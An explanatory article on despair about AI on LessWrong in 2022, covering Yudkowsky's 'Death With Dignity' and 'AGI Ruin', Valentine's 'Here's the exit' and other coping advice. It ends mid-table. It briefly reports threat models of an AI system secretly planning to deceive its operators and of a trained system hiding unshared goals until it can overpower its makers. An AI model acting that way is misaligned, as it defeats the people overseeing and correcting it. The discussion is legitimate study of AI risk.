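# Valentine's "Here's the exit" and despair about AI on LessWrong in 2022

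## What made despair about AI a subject on LessWrong in 2022?

LessWrong is a public internet forum about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence, founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher. In 2022 many of its readers wrote that they felt frightened, depressed or burnt out over what they expected AI to do. Much of this mood came from two very bleak essays that Yudkowsky published in April and June. In November a member who writes as Valentine answered these readers with a post called "Here's the exit". Valentine, who had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on thinking, argued that the terror came from older pain held in the body and that people could step out of it.

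The fear is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI as capable as humans across most kinds of thinking. AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what people want them to. Yudkowsky co-founded a nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to work on it. People on the forum often compare their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

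MIRI's leaders were gloomy well before 2022. In December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the research push it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", according to a later MIRI strategy update. In November 2021 MIRI published a discussion in which somebody asked Yudkowsky how he would redirect the field's researchers. He answered that he did not know, that the situation looked incredibly grim, and that the best preparation for unforeseen luck was probably "trying to die with more dignity". The phrase seems to have attracted little attention until he based a post on it.

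### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He began by stating flatly that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard. He wrote that MIRI had not solved it either, but at least knew that it hadn't. Among other people's research, he singled out the work of Chris Olah, who studies the inside of neural networks to work out what they are computing. Yudkowsky imagined this work one day letting somebody at the AI company DeepMind warn that a system may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know, because detecting such a plan does not teach anyone how to build a system without one. The project would continue because the warning might be wrong and competitors were close behind. If DeepMind and its rival Anthropic both held back, Yudkowsky added, Facebook's AI lab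 would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Anyone who believes this has a problem with motivation. When the chance of survival rounds to 0%, a project that doubles it moves it from 0% to 0%, and it is hard to get out of bed for that. Yudkowsky proposed a change of goal: stop aiming at survival, which people will probably not get, and aim at helping humanity die with a little more dignity, which they can get. He then gave dignity a technical meaning. It is a gain in humanity's log odds of survival, that is, in the logarithm of the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and each doubling of the odds is worth one bit wherever it happens:

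| Chance of survival | Odds before | Odds after | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 1 to 99,999 | 1 to 49,999 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 49 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.00 |
| 80% to 90% | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 1.17 |

The second row is a gain of one percentage point in probability, and the third is a gain of almost seventeen. The two gains are about equal in log odds, so someone who starts from a low probability can still see progress from their work.

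Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, disliked most of the post's wording but liked this part. He gave an example in which he put the risk of doom at 20%, Yudkowsky put it at 99%, and researchers then made a large advance. His own figure might fall to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%. They would disagree wildly about how many percentage points the advance was worth, but could still agree that it was worth roughly one bit.

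Another reader pointed out that the measure goes wrong if people treat it as their ultimate goal. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of leaving the probability of survival at 0.1% or at 1%. The average is 0.55%, which is better than a sure 0.5%. But the gamble's log odds average about −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the sure 0.5%, so a person maximising expected dignity would turn down the better option. Yudkowsky answered that the long-run goal is to maximise probability itself, and that dignity is a short-run goal for while the odds are still very low.

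Yudkowsky called it ridiculous to read this as advice to stop trying, since accepting death does not improve the log odds of survival. He did say that he had tried hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and that this had burnt him out to some degree. He had chosen deliberately to work that hard and did not regret it, but he was now taking some time partly off and trying a little less hard.

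Much of the post is about two ways of avoiding the bad news. One is to reason that if my plan cannot work we are all dead anyway, so I may as well assume it works. Yudkowsky objected that people who reason like this never do it only once. They meet another unpleasant fact, assume that away too, and do not keep count. Five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, are all true together only about 0.2% of the time, so a person who relies on all five is almost certainly planning for a world they don't live in. He thought that if humanity did survive, it would be because something unexpectedly went right and some people had stayed realistic enough to make use of it.

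The other escape is a desperate plan that breaks ordinary ethics because the stakes are so high. He argued that such plans do not work. Someone who weighs the consequences and decides to rob a bank for the poor has left out most of the consequences. Lying to keep people calm fails in a similar way, because if good people lie, nobody can rely on what they say, and they can no longer work together when it matters.

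He also considered whether he should be telling people any of this. He did not want anyone wailing in the streets, though he minded less if they broke down in private or with a trusted friend. But he had spent some time trying not to panic people, which hadn't helped, and he saw no plans left for a panic to disrupt. He thought humanity's chances were slightly better if people could talk about the danger plainly, even if some of those who overheard did unhelpful things.

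### Whether he meant it

The post's April Fool's Day date left it unclear whether Yudkowsky was serious. The last question in the post asks whether the whole thing is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, or rather that it is a preview of what he might need to say later if matters really got that desperate. He then tells the questioner to decide which world to live in by working out what is true.

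One reader objected that if Yudkowsky did think matters were that desperate, this answer was a lie of the kind he had just condemned. Yudkowsky replied that liars intend to deceive, and that 1 April was an unusually good day for saying certain things. Another reader took the joke as a way out left for people who would rather not believe the rest. A third, who was angrier, knew of three people who had lost most of a day or more trying to stop thinking about the post. This reader thought it mean-spirited to blur sarcasm and sincerity when so many readers treated Yudkowsky as an authority.

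A colleague at MIRI eventually posted a clarification, endorsed by Yudkowsky and Soares, that only the title and the last answer were jokes and the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view. The colleague wrote that much of MIRI's research leadership did think humanity's chances were very low, but that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its staff to think in terms of dying with dignity. Not everyone on its research team put the chance of success below 5%, and the colleague cited a survey from the previous spring in which five MIRI researchers had put the risk at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98%.

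Those five numbers are estimates of how likely it was that the future would turn out drastically less valuable than it could have been, because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. This is broader than p(doom). It includes extinction, but as one respondent complained, it could also include a future much better than the present that might have been better still. Of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk who received the survey, 44 replied, and their median answer to this question was 30%. At MIRI, five of the 17 people who received it replied, which is too few to show what MIRI as a whole believed. Their answers still show that its researchers disagreed, since three of the five put the chance of avoiding this outcome at 30% or more.

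### How readers took it

The most common objection was to the attitude, and even people who shared much of the pessimism raised it. One reader wrote that, whatever the odds, taking "dignity" as the goal was emotionally tantamount to giving up. This reader expected it to produce "ineffective doomerism" and preferred to make a plan and get to work. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply that proposed a different attitude, also called the framing demotivating and depressing. Another reader felt as if they were going crazy when they saw how many people had upvoted the post, and asked somebody to explain its purpose.

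Some people answered that the post had spurred them on. One concluded from it that nobody knew what to do, decided to try to solve alignment, and set aside four days that month to start. Another realised that the problem could not be left to the experts. About a year later, a commenter guessed from occasional conversations with newcomers that most people who had entered the field since April 2022 had done so mainly because of this post. Someone else thought that quite unlikely. A third would not go as far as "most", but had heard newcomers mention it more than any other post. Nobody counted, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the claim that the post could only demoralise people is wrong.

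Yudkowsky's post hurt some readers. One who defended his right to publish it still expected it to do psychological harm, and another said it had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on living with the idea of doom. Others felt calmer because it was frank. These reactions come only from readers who chose to comment, and those most upset by the post may well have said nothing.

Another worry was that people without hope would do something reckless, and the thread soon included an example. A commenter wrote that a cornered rat should always fight, and suggested mass propaganda, shutting down the world's supply of computer chips and shunning researchers who make AI more capable. Yudkowsky asked whether this would save the world. The commenter admitted that the odds were low and that the point was to buy time. Yudkowsky then asked whether the plan was to do the bad thing when everybody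 would almost certainly die anyway, even if the plan worked. He told the commenter to step back, and not to damage the reputation of people who were watching for a real opportunity. This is a good argument, but it can only persuade people who are still willing to work out whether a plan will succeed, and the worry was about people who no longer are. Yudkowsky had partly conceded this in the post, where he wrote that he had failed to teach some of his self-described fans whatever made him safe to be around.

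### "AGI Ruin"

One commenter had upvoted the April post mainly because of a private draft in which Yudkowsky listed the reasons humanity was doomed. The commenter wrote that the draft was so informative that they would have given several months of their life to read it. Yudkowsky published the list in June 2022 as *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. In the preamble, he explained that he had tried several times to write a well-organised account and failed, partly because each reader wanted a different point addressed first. He was giving up and publishing "a poorly organized list of individual rants" instead.

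The core of the argument is that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters. While an AI is too weak to overpower its makers, they can correct their mistakes, but once it is strong enough, a serious mistake kills everyone. Methods that worked on the weak system may fail on the strong one, because it can now overpower them. Training adds to the problem. Developers can reward a system for behaving in a friendly way, but that does not make it share their goals, and the difference may only show once it is powerful. Waiting does not help if another laboratory will go ahead. Yudkowsky thought people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. A textbook from the future would list the simple tricks that work for alignment, but the people making the first critical attempt will not have it. Such tricks can take a long time to find. For decades,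 most neural networks used a complicated, fragile function called the sigmoid at each unit, until researchers found that a much simpler one, which outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones alone, worked much better.

He set a modest bar for success. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, in which one reader put his points into a clearer order, stresses that "aligned" here means only that the AI does not cause an existential catastrophe.

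Christiano replied the same month in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that AI systems might well take control from humanity permanently, and that a lot of work described as alignment avoided the central difficulties. But he thought Yudkowsky repeatedly moved from the claim that the first critical attempt has to succeed to the much stronger claim that nobody can learn anything useful from earlier failures. Christiano also expected AI systems to substantially help with alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous. Much of the despair depends on this disagreement. If weaker systems fail in instructive ways, researchers in effect get many attempts, and the chance of survival need not be anywhere near zero.

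People who worked on alignment also had to take in Yudkowsky's low opinion of their work. In the November 2021 discussion he had said that almost everybody in the field was "bouncing off the real hard problems" and doing research that would predictably be useless. A commenter on the April post wrote that this had left some people feeling hung out to dry. Yudkowsky seemed to expect nearly every approach to fail, including those that drew on his own ideas, and had not told the people pursuing them what to do instead.

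### What MIRI did next

In the April thread one reader had answered that if alignment had a 0% chance, governments should stop anyone from building AGI, and that a serious attempt at this might have better than even odds. Most of the replies were sceptical, and one told the reader to try the easier task of getting dangerous virus research banned first. Two years later MIRI had moved much closer to the reader's position. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that its top priority was now broad public communication and policy change, although it would still support some technical research. It had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. In April 2025 MIRI (2025) gave the same reason for the change, that trends in the field pointed increasingly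 to disaster.

Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to the general public in September 2025 with a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. During the fundraiser that followed, in a discussion that ran into January 2026, MIRI told a questioner that it meant to try things unlike its past work, so outsiders would find it hard to judge its plans by its record, except perhaps by how the book had gone.

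## What does "Here's the exit" claim, and do its arguments hold?

On 21 November 2022, Valentine posted "Here's the exit" on LessWrong for people who were frightened and couldn't stop thinking about AI. He told them that no plan for dealing with AI would cure their dread, because the dread wasn't really about AI. He didn't address whether Yudkowsky was right, which the site's readers had been arguing about for months.

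Valentine was drawing on his own past. He co-founded CFAR in 2012, after about a decade of trying to save the world, and left in 2018. His short biography on the forum says he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug", and tried to quit cold turkey. In the post, he wrote that the worst of it was in 2015 and 2016, when everything felt epic and even how CFAR dealt with garbage at its workshops seemed to bear on humanity's survival. At other times he collapsed into despair. He wrote that he more or less had to break down to stop, and that this led to a brush with severe depression and suicide.

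Valentine had tried out some of these ideas in "We're already in AI takeoff", which he posted in March 2022, a few weeks before "Death With Dignity". He argued that self-spreading patterns of thought, which he called egregores or hypercreatures, already make people stupid, and that technical alignment was probably the wrong question to start from. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that the people who had contributed most to alignment had worked on concrete questions, and that groups devoted to exotic mental training tended to turn inward and quarrel. Valentine agreed, and said that seeing this happen at CFAR was a major reason he had drifted away from the group. He said he was describing a problem and had no research programme to propose. "Here's the exit" describes one of these self-spreading patterns and proposes a response to it.

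The post had 100 points, 178 comments and five reviews in February 2025. GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative site for reading the forum, lists it with 115 points and 180 comments. Downvotes lower a post's points, so a modest score with this many comments usually means that people disagreed about it.

### How the fear is supposed to work

Valentine gave his clearest account in the comments, replying to Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had objected to parts of the post. He described someone who has a pain inside and a habit of distracting themselves from it. They can't escape the pain, so their mind projects it onto something in the outside world. Whenever they notice a little of the pain, they think it is about that thing. If the thing is AI, they read about AI, model it and make plans. This relieves the pain for a while by keeping their attention off their body, but doesn't address the cause,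 so the pain returns and they have to think about AI again.

Valentine meant the comparison with addiction literally. He defined addiction in the post as finding a way to bear an intolerable sensation without dealing with its cause, until the distraction becomes automatic. A commenter doubted this, pointing out that about a billion people are addicted to caffeine just because they drink coffee regularly. Valentine replied that tiredness becomes intolerable when people decide it is wrong to feel tired, and that he had got rid of the pull of coffee by going through withdrawal several times and paying attention to how it felt. The commenter answered that "intolerable" loses much of its meaning if it covers every feeling people act to avoid, and suggested "unpleasant" instead, but did not think this mattered much to the rest of the post. I think it matters somewhat, because the theory depends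 on a pain strong enough to control somebody's life, and a definition that also covers wanting a coffee does not show that such a pain exists.

Valentine wrote that the fear then spreads, because people who act from it alarm the bodies of those around them, who get caught up in it too. The thoughts best at causing this alarm, he argued, are the ones that survive. He admired how skilfully Yudkowsky wove "terror and insight together", and thought Yudkowsky's gloomy announcement had made the game more gripping, though he doubted that Yudkowsky had consciously intended this. One reader recognised the social side of this account. Some of their friends proclaimed the end of the world every time a new AI model came out, and seemed to compete over who was most worried, since being worried showed that you were clever enough to see the danger.

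Valentine's claim was about why people become fixated on the arguments for AI risk. He said repeatedly that he was not denying the risk, and that the arguments might be perfectly correct.

Valentine's evidence was mostly his own experience and an analogy. When the news reports a mass shooting, some people are saddened and others completely lose their composure. Since they all heard about the same event, he concluded that the difference lies in what hidden pain it sets off. But someone might also react more strongly because they live near the shooting, have children the same age as the victims, or are more easily upset. The example shows that the event alone doesn't determine how people react, but it doesn't show that the stronger reaction comes from old pain.

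A commenter who knew two people in a similar spiral about the environment offered a simpler explanation. Both people seemed to have ordinary anxiety, and worrying about the planet gave them a flattering reason for it, which kept them from talking to a friend or seeing a doctor. This explanation is close to Valentine's but doesn't assume any buried pain.

### The way out

Valentine described the way out as getting sober. He advised readers to pause when thoughts about AI come up, notice what they can feel in their bodies, breathe for a few seconds, and carry on with what they were doing. They should repeat this in small doses, without forcing it. He warned that many people go blank when they first look inward, and that the painful feeling gets stronger for a time, as in withdrawal from a drug. He recommended the free videos of Irene Lyon, who teaches people to process trauma, and invited anyone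 the videos didn't suit to write to him.

One reader thought this was not much of an exit for such a bombastic title, and compared it to texting an alcoholic friend a link to the Alcoholics Anonymous homepage. Another suggested exercise, which uses up the body's stress chemicals and interrupts the cycle. Neither pausing nor exercise depends on the theory, so somebody whose fear has nothing to do with old pain may still feel better after stopping to breathe.

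### Whether terror needs an illusion

The post's boldest claim is that "you have to live in a kind of mental illusion" to be terrified of the end of the world. One commenter thought it very plausible that pain unrelated to AI was behind at least some of the terror, and would have found it very valuable to read that this is true of *some* people, with ways to find out whether you are one of them. But Valentine said it of everyone who was terrified. Another reader, who strongly downvoted the post, wrote that they just wanted to keep the people they loved from dying and that there was no game in it.

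Others said they expected AGI to wipe out humanity but felt nothing like what Valentine described. He told them the post was not written for them, and probably not for most people on the forum. One reader wished he had let them work this out sooner.

These calm pessimists show that a person can believe in the danger without being terrified of it, but they do not refute Valentine, because he was talking about people who are terrified. A counterexample would be someone terrified of AI who had no older pain behind the fear. Valentine's theory gives little reason to believe anyone who claims to be such a person, because he held that people inside the illusion cannot tell that they are. A commenter suggested that Valentine get round this by listing a dozen or so signs of being in the game, so that readers could check which were true of them and everyone could see how common it was.

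Two readers described fears that were older than their interest in AI. The first had worried about nuclear war and environmental collapse when young, and after a decade or two concluded that the root of these worries was a wish not to die. This fits Valentine's account quite well, since the feared catastrophe changed and the fear beneath it did not. The second had understood death at the age of five and spent years in a sometimes incapacitating dread, which they escaped mainly by learning not to think about it. This reader now suspected that the habit made it harder to think clearly about AI, because people who really feel that their life is in danger do not let themselves waste time on work that won't help. Valentine would agree that avoiding the feeling did damage, but the reader concluded that the fear was justified.

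In the exchange with Ngo, Valentine said he had meant only that the fear fuels an illusion, never that it is one. This claim is easier to defend than the one in the post, where he told people stressed about AI that they were hallucinating.

### The locked room

Valentine also proposed a test for whether you are perceiving reality accurately. You fail it if your body is in fight-or-flight, with a racing heart and quick breath, but your survival does not depend on what you do in the next few minutes.

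A commenter proposed a counterexample to this rule. You are locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a lock with a five-digit code, so there are 100,000 codes to try. Trying one per second takes up to 27.8 hours, and about half that on average. If you have three days to live, you could do nothing for 44 hours and still have time to try every code. Your survival therefore doesn't depend on the next few minutes, but you would be right to think you are in mortal danger.

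Somebody replied that the rule is about the body's emergency response, which prepares people to fight or run from an attacker. There is nobody to fight in the locked room and nowhere to run. You need the patience to go through the codes without losing your place, and panic makes that harder.

This reply shows that panic would be unhelpful, but Valentine had said that it would be a mistake about reality. The prisoner may know exactly how many codes there are, how long they take and how soon thirst will kill, and still have a pounding heart. The rule works better if we treat the pounding heart as an estimate that danger is seconds away. That estimate is wrong about the timing, though the person may be right about everything else. But "hallucination" is much too strong a word for this error, since it would also apply to anyone whose heart races the night before an exam.

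Even so, several critics thought this was the best part of the post. One commenter said more plainly that the older, emotional part of the brain keeps preparing the body for immediate physical action, even when a problem can't be solved that way. Another reader agreed that a threat more than minutes away shouldn't set off fight-or-flight, and said that for them it didn't. They had worried about being too calm, so they deliberately pictured the end of the world to check whether they were deceiving themselves, and felt a quiet, meditative sadness.

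### LessWrong as a game

Valentine applied his argument to LessWrong as a whole as well as to individual readers. He wrote that really facing AI risk "isn't what LW is actually about", and that its members were collectively playing a game that had to look like facing it. In his account, the players need the problem to seem just barely solvable, with regular setbacks. He thought that if the game affected the real danger at all, it made the danger worse.

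One commenter objected that several things happen on LessWrong at once, and that some people there think usefully about AI without harming anyone. Another agreed that most of the discussion made no real progress, but wasn't sure the cause was psychological, since alignment may just be a hard problem that few people can contribute to. Either cause would produce a lot of worried discussion and little progress, so Valentine would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as progress by people who had taken his advice.

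The same difficulty arose with an apparent symptom. A reader found it suspicious that the people most scared of AGI were also the most scared of *not* developing it. Someone else questioned whether this was true, and added that it could have an innocent explanation. During the Second World War, the people who thought nuclear weapons would decide the war might have been roughly the same people who thought them catastrophically dangerous, because both views follow from expecting the weapons to be very powerful.

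Valentine did not try to settle the matter. He told the first objector that pointing out the post's weaknesses was right by the forum's norms, but that he had written it to offer trapped people a way out and did not care about that for this piece.

### Getting sober first

The claim with the largest practical consequences is that nobody can meaningfully help with AI until they are sober. Valentine said he was oversimplifying a bit, but he also wrote that "tortured mortals need not apply".

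Ngo agreed with much of the post. He thought that decisions driven by deep fear often turn out badly, and paying attention to his body had helped with his annoyance while reading. But he rejected the choice between being drunk and being sober. People can do good work while they gradually come to terms with their emotions, and he expected that almost all the important work in history was done by people somewhere in that process. He also noted that "process your trauma first" resembles the thinking it is supposed to cure, since it too makes everything else wait until you have dealt with one consideration. Another commenter said that they and several friends had become stuck on healing just as others get stuck on AI.

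Valentine answered that he was not asking people to heal all their traumas before working on AI, only to deal with the specific structure that turns inner pain into fear of an outside threat. He saw "basically no point" in their working on AI risk until they had done that, or could at least watch the structure operating and reliably stop it from taking over. He summed this up as having to see through the illusion first.

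Ngo objected to that version as well, and asked how seeing through the illusion was related to healing trauma. Valentine said that for practical purposes they were the same thing. So after the clarification he requires less healing, but he still thinks people have to finish some emotional work before their other work is worth doing. He thought it almost a tautology that you cannot consciously take part in reality while you are under an illusion. I don't think it is, because a researcher can be quite wrong about why they are afraid and still run a sound experiment. The experiment does not depend on where the fear came from.

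Some readers' experience supports a more modest claim. One said the advice would have been tremendously good for them, for their wellbeing and for whether they did good or harm, though they still thought AI might kill everyone. Another had often thought about AI strategy as a form of escapism, and being able to stop was a key step towards making progress on the problem. But this person had rarely managed to stop by looking inward. They had become more secure socially, so that they no longer depended on being the sort of person who worries about AI, and had bound themselves with strict rules. If these methods worked, there are ways to stop other than the one Valentine describes.

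One reader said the claim could be tested by giving the same research problem to one group in "doom mode" and another in "sober mode". Another asked what a sober response would look like for someone whose job is AI safety. Valentine declined to guess and said people would see what to do once their heads had cleared.

### The charge of manipulation

Many of the angriest comments were about how Valentine wrote. He told readers that if they needed to know what to do about the real AI problem, the need came from their addiction to the game. This is hard for a reader to dispute, because any disagreement can be treated as a symptom of the addiction. To show how general the method is, one critic applied it to Red Sox fans, who could also be told that they are addicted to suffering and should listen to their bodies.

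Another commenter called the writing "gaslighty" and thought it pressed people to drop their defences and accept Valentine's way of seeing things. Valentine denied this and said he would respect whatever readers chose to do with what he showed them. He said he had left out the usual caveats because, in his experience, careful language pushes people in this state back into thinking, which they are trying to get away from. He compared leaving them out to speaking Spanish to a shop assistant from Mexico. The reader he was answering didn't accept the comparison and thought it was bad to be less rigorous on purpose to get a certain reaction.

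The commenter who had complained of gaslighting suggested that Valentine could have said at the start whom the post was for. Valentine granted that this might have been a good idea if he had spent longer on the post, and that it might have let other readers relax. It would have taken one sentence. Frightened readers are the least able to dismiss a confident stranger's account of their own minds, so they had the most to gain from a warning that it might not fit them.

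For at least one reader, the post did the opposite of what Valentine wanted. This reader already used body-based methods and trauma work, limited their exposure to AI risk, and agreed with much of what they skimmed. Reading the post still made them feel awful, highly activated and helpless, so they stopped. They thought it taught the same self-distrust it was meant to cure. Others were grateful, including one who wished they had read it in 2018, when they were spiralling badly. Another, who had suffered severe distress focused on ideas they met in the community, thanked Valentine for raising the subject but said plainly that the community had not caused the distress.

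LessWrong asks its members to review old posts about a year after they appear. One reviewer, who had just found this one, wished they had read its point about the body's emergency systems a year earlier. The critic who wrote the harshest long assessment also praised that point and said many people on the forum needed the core message. But this critic thought Valentine had committed the typical mind fallacy by noticing a mistake of his own and assuming everyone else was making it, and concluded that the essay had opened some readers' eyes but still lowered the quality of thinking on the site. I think this is a fair judgement of the argument, though it gives little weight to the people who said they recognised themselves in the essay.

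### What he wrote later

In the comments, Valentine claimed that the main hope for dealing with the real problem was for people to have more shared "breathing room". A reader urged him to argue for this properly, and on 31 December 2022 he published "Slack matters more than any outcome".

Valentine returned to the subject of doom in June 2025 with *Consider chilling out in 2028*, which offers a more specific theory. He asks readers to suppose that many very clever people were hurt as infants, before they had words or a concept of other people, and that the infant inside can only cry by making the whole world look horrifying. In this account, when others agree that everything is terrible, the infant feels heard but nobody comforts it, so it cries louder.

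He is much less sure this time. He writes that he doesn't know whether anything like this is happening on LessWrong. He admits that if it isn't, that might be hard to show, and that people who are confident in their view of AI could sensibly ignore the idea as a "hard-to-falsify distraction". This concedes much of what his critics had said in 2022. He had also preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book and supported their campaign, despite his doubts about frightening people into action. He argued that alarm is useful in a burning house, but that if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, alarm only leaves people exhausted as well as trapped.

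Valentine asked the community to pause in January 2028 if the situation still feels basically as it did in 2025, with doom always just around the corner, and consider whether emotional work matters more than AI strategy. He chose 2028 because of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. The first commenter replied that this was far too early, because most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely and did not expect anything particularly terrible by 2028. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 already expects little to happen by 2028, so a quiet 2028 would give them no reason to think that old pain has distorted their judgement.

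## What other ways of living with the fear were proposed?

People on LessWrong had been giving each other advice about this fear for seven months before Valentine posted "Here's the exit". On 13 April 2022, less than two weeks after "Death With Dignity", Ruby, one of the people who run the site, posted *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (Ruby, 2022), which gave six pieces of advice. Ruby told readers to work out for themselves what they expected to happen, to be gentle with themselves, and to find a way of coping that kept them in touch with reality. Ruby also advised them not to do anything rash, because even the people who expected AGI soonest thought it was years away. The last two pieces of advice were that they might have to be patient about helping, and that they should talk to others before starting any irreversible political action.

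One reader couldn't follow the first piece of advice because, despite reading the forum for a long time, they could not judge the technical arguments. They had only the impression that most people there expected them to die and thought they should borrow money for a machine learning degree. Others replied that loans were unnecessary because funders would pay for training, and that there were other ways to help. Another reader could find no flaw in the case for doom, but suspected that the right blogs could have convinced them just as easily about hyperinflation or animal suffering.

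The same month, two members, Scammell and DivineMango (2022), gathered the advice into a list, *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, which they revised in April 2023. They wanted to help people keep both their wellbeing and their sense of direction. They wrote that there is no right way to respond emotionally, that advice which suits one person may harm another, and that anyone in a crisis should see a professional. They sorted the posts about AI into those on wellbeing and those on determination. They put "Here's the exit" under wellbeing and described it as a "controversial" escape from terror "for those who really need it". They thus presented it as one option among many, whereas Valentine had made getting sober a condition of useful work.

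### A goal worth getting up for

Jeffrey Ladish, who was working on AI risk, agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked the name. When he searched for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill people choosing to end their lives. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrowed a term from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that a losing player could still draw to win. A player who is far behind and only tries to limit the damage will almost always lose, so it is better to work out which card could save the game and plan for drawing it, even if that is unlikely. Ladish did not know of any outs for AI, so he expected much of the work to be looking for them.

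A commenter objected that Magic players know what is in their deck, and nobody has such a list for AI. People who play to the outs they can think of may wreck outs they never noticed. For example, if somebody decides that the only hope is to buy time, some very harmful ways of slowing AI down will start to look reasonable, but only because this person has unknowingly assumed that nobody else will find a better solution.

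Ladish replied that most crazy or violent plans are unlikely to work, and that he worried more about people not making plans at all. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. The commenter expected the post to do most readers good, but pointed out that causing huge damage is much easier than solving alignment, so a few reckless readers could outweigh the rest. Ladish answered that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. Aum isn't a very reassuring example, since its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

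Ruby had a different doubt about the advice. In *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), he questioned whether many people can believe that a goal is almost out of reach and still feel motivated by it. He remembered Yudkowsky claiming that most people cannot work hard on a plan unless they feel it has at least a 70% chance of success. People can feel that confident of gaining a little dignity even when they think survival is unlikely. Ruby suspected that people who play to their outs either overrate their chances without admitting it or change their goal to playing well, which he considered the same as pursuing dignity.

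Ladish's advice keeps people thinking about AI, but in a better mood. That might just make the habit Valentine described more comfortable for someone caught in it.

### Whether bad odds require a bad mood

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued that people can expect the worst without feeling terrible. In the central passage of his "Emotionally Confronting a Probably Doomed World", which Scammell and DivineMango quote, he grants that the expected future is sad and horrible but asks which theorem about ideal agents requires him to be "downtrodden and glum". He argues that people who think they are living in a tragedy behave like characters in one, and that since nobody is writing the story, they can look at the situation and do whatever makes them strongest and happiest.

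Yudkowsky had defended sorrow years earlier in his essay "Feeling Rational". He argued that an emotion can be rational if it rests on a true belief, so someone who correctly believes that something terrible has happened has no reason to argue themselves out of grief. He wrote that he did not look for "fake consolations and false silver linings".

Yudkowsky defended sorrow as a reasonable response to bad news, and Turner denied that it was compulsory, so both can be right. Neither gives much practical help. Somebody who can't sleep will not feel better on learning that sorrow isn't logically required, and "Feeling Rational" doesn't say how much grief is enough. Ruby also thought that Turner's post read like a pep talk. He agreed with making the remaining time "valiant and exciting and awesome", as Turner put it, but thought people should first sit with their estimate of doom and let it hurt.

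"Feeling Rational" holds that an emotion is rational whenever it rests on a true belief, which makes fear of a real danger rational. Valentine, who tied terror to an illusion, disagrees with the essay more sharply than Turner does. If the essay is right, Valentine can object only to the form the fear takes in the body.

### How hard to work

Anna Salamon, who co-founded CFAR with Valentine and others, wrote *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* in July 2022 for people who had put parts of their lives on hold because they saw AI as an emergency. She gave two tests for whether doing so makes sense. The first is how long the emergency will last. Skipping sleep may help someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but not someone who has a year. The second is how well people know what to do about it. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly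 what they need, and may sensibly take a mind-numbing job with very long hours. Salamon argued that people who don't know what will help should keep the generally useful things they would otherwise give up, such as curiosity, friendships and the energy to learn something new.

Salamon would not have been surprised if the period of highest risk was only a couple of years away, or more than thirty. But her conclusion depended mostly on the second test. She thought people poorly understood how to make AI safe, and that many of those burning themselves out might contribute at least as much, even over five years, if they built up general abilities instead. A clear plan would therefore weaken her argument more than short timelines would. She allowed that overwork might make sense for the few people with a better plan than most, though she had doubts about that too.

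Salamon also suspected, without much confidence, that some people are drawn to AI risk because they hope an emergency will clear the clutter from their lives and show them what they care about. A later reviewer felt a similar attraction to emergencies, because they force every move and leave no awkwardness or uncertainty. Salamon's suspicion is quite close to Valentine's idea that people caught up in the crisis get something from it. But she did not ask her readers to find an old wound, and they can apply her two tests without knowing why they are afraid.

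### What counts as having done well

Duncan Sabien and Gretta Duleba wrote companion posts, "A Way to Be Okay" and "Another Way to Be Okay". Sabien's advice resembles that of the Stoics, who taught people to value only what they control. In the passage that Scammell and DivineMango quote, he suggests that people base their identity on doing the best they can with what they have, and count that as victory. The end of the species would still be a terrible loss, but it "can't quite cut at the core of you". Duleba offered a mix of strategies based on presence and acceptance, including advice on how to grieve.

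The top comment on Sabien's post said that one version of this seemed self-deceptive. Ruby guessed that the complaint was about redefining victory because real victory is out of reach, and wasn't sure that Sabien had suggested this. Ruby thought doom may change a person's strategy but not what they value. Another difficulty is that "the best I could" has no natural upper limit. Someone who already feels guilty about resting can always find another hour they might have worked, and so would fail Sabien's standard as well as the old one.

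Sabien's method can protect people from feeling that they have failed. It helps less with the fear of dying or of losing their children, because that fear isn't about how well they have done.

### Reasons to be less afraid

Two posts questioned the belief itself. Justis Mills, in "Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much", argued that predicting even the fairly near future is hard, and that doom is a catchy idea and so probably overstated. In the example that Scammell and DivineMango reproduce, he supposed a 2% chance of an AI apocalypse and compared it with other ways to die:

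| Cause of death | Approximate lifetime chance |
|---|---|
| Car crash | 1% |
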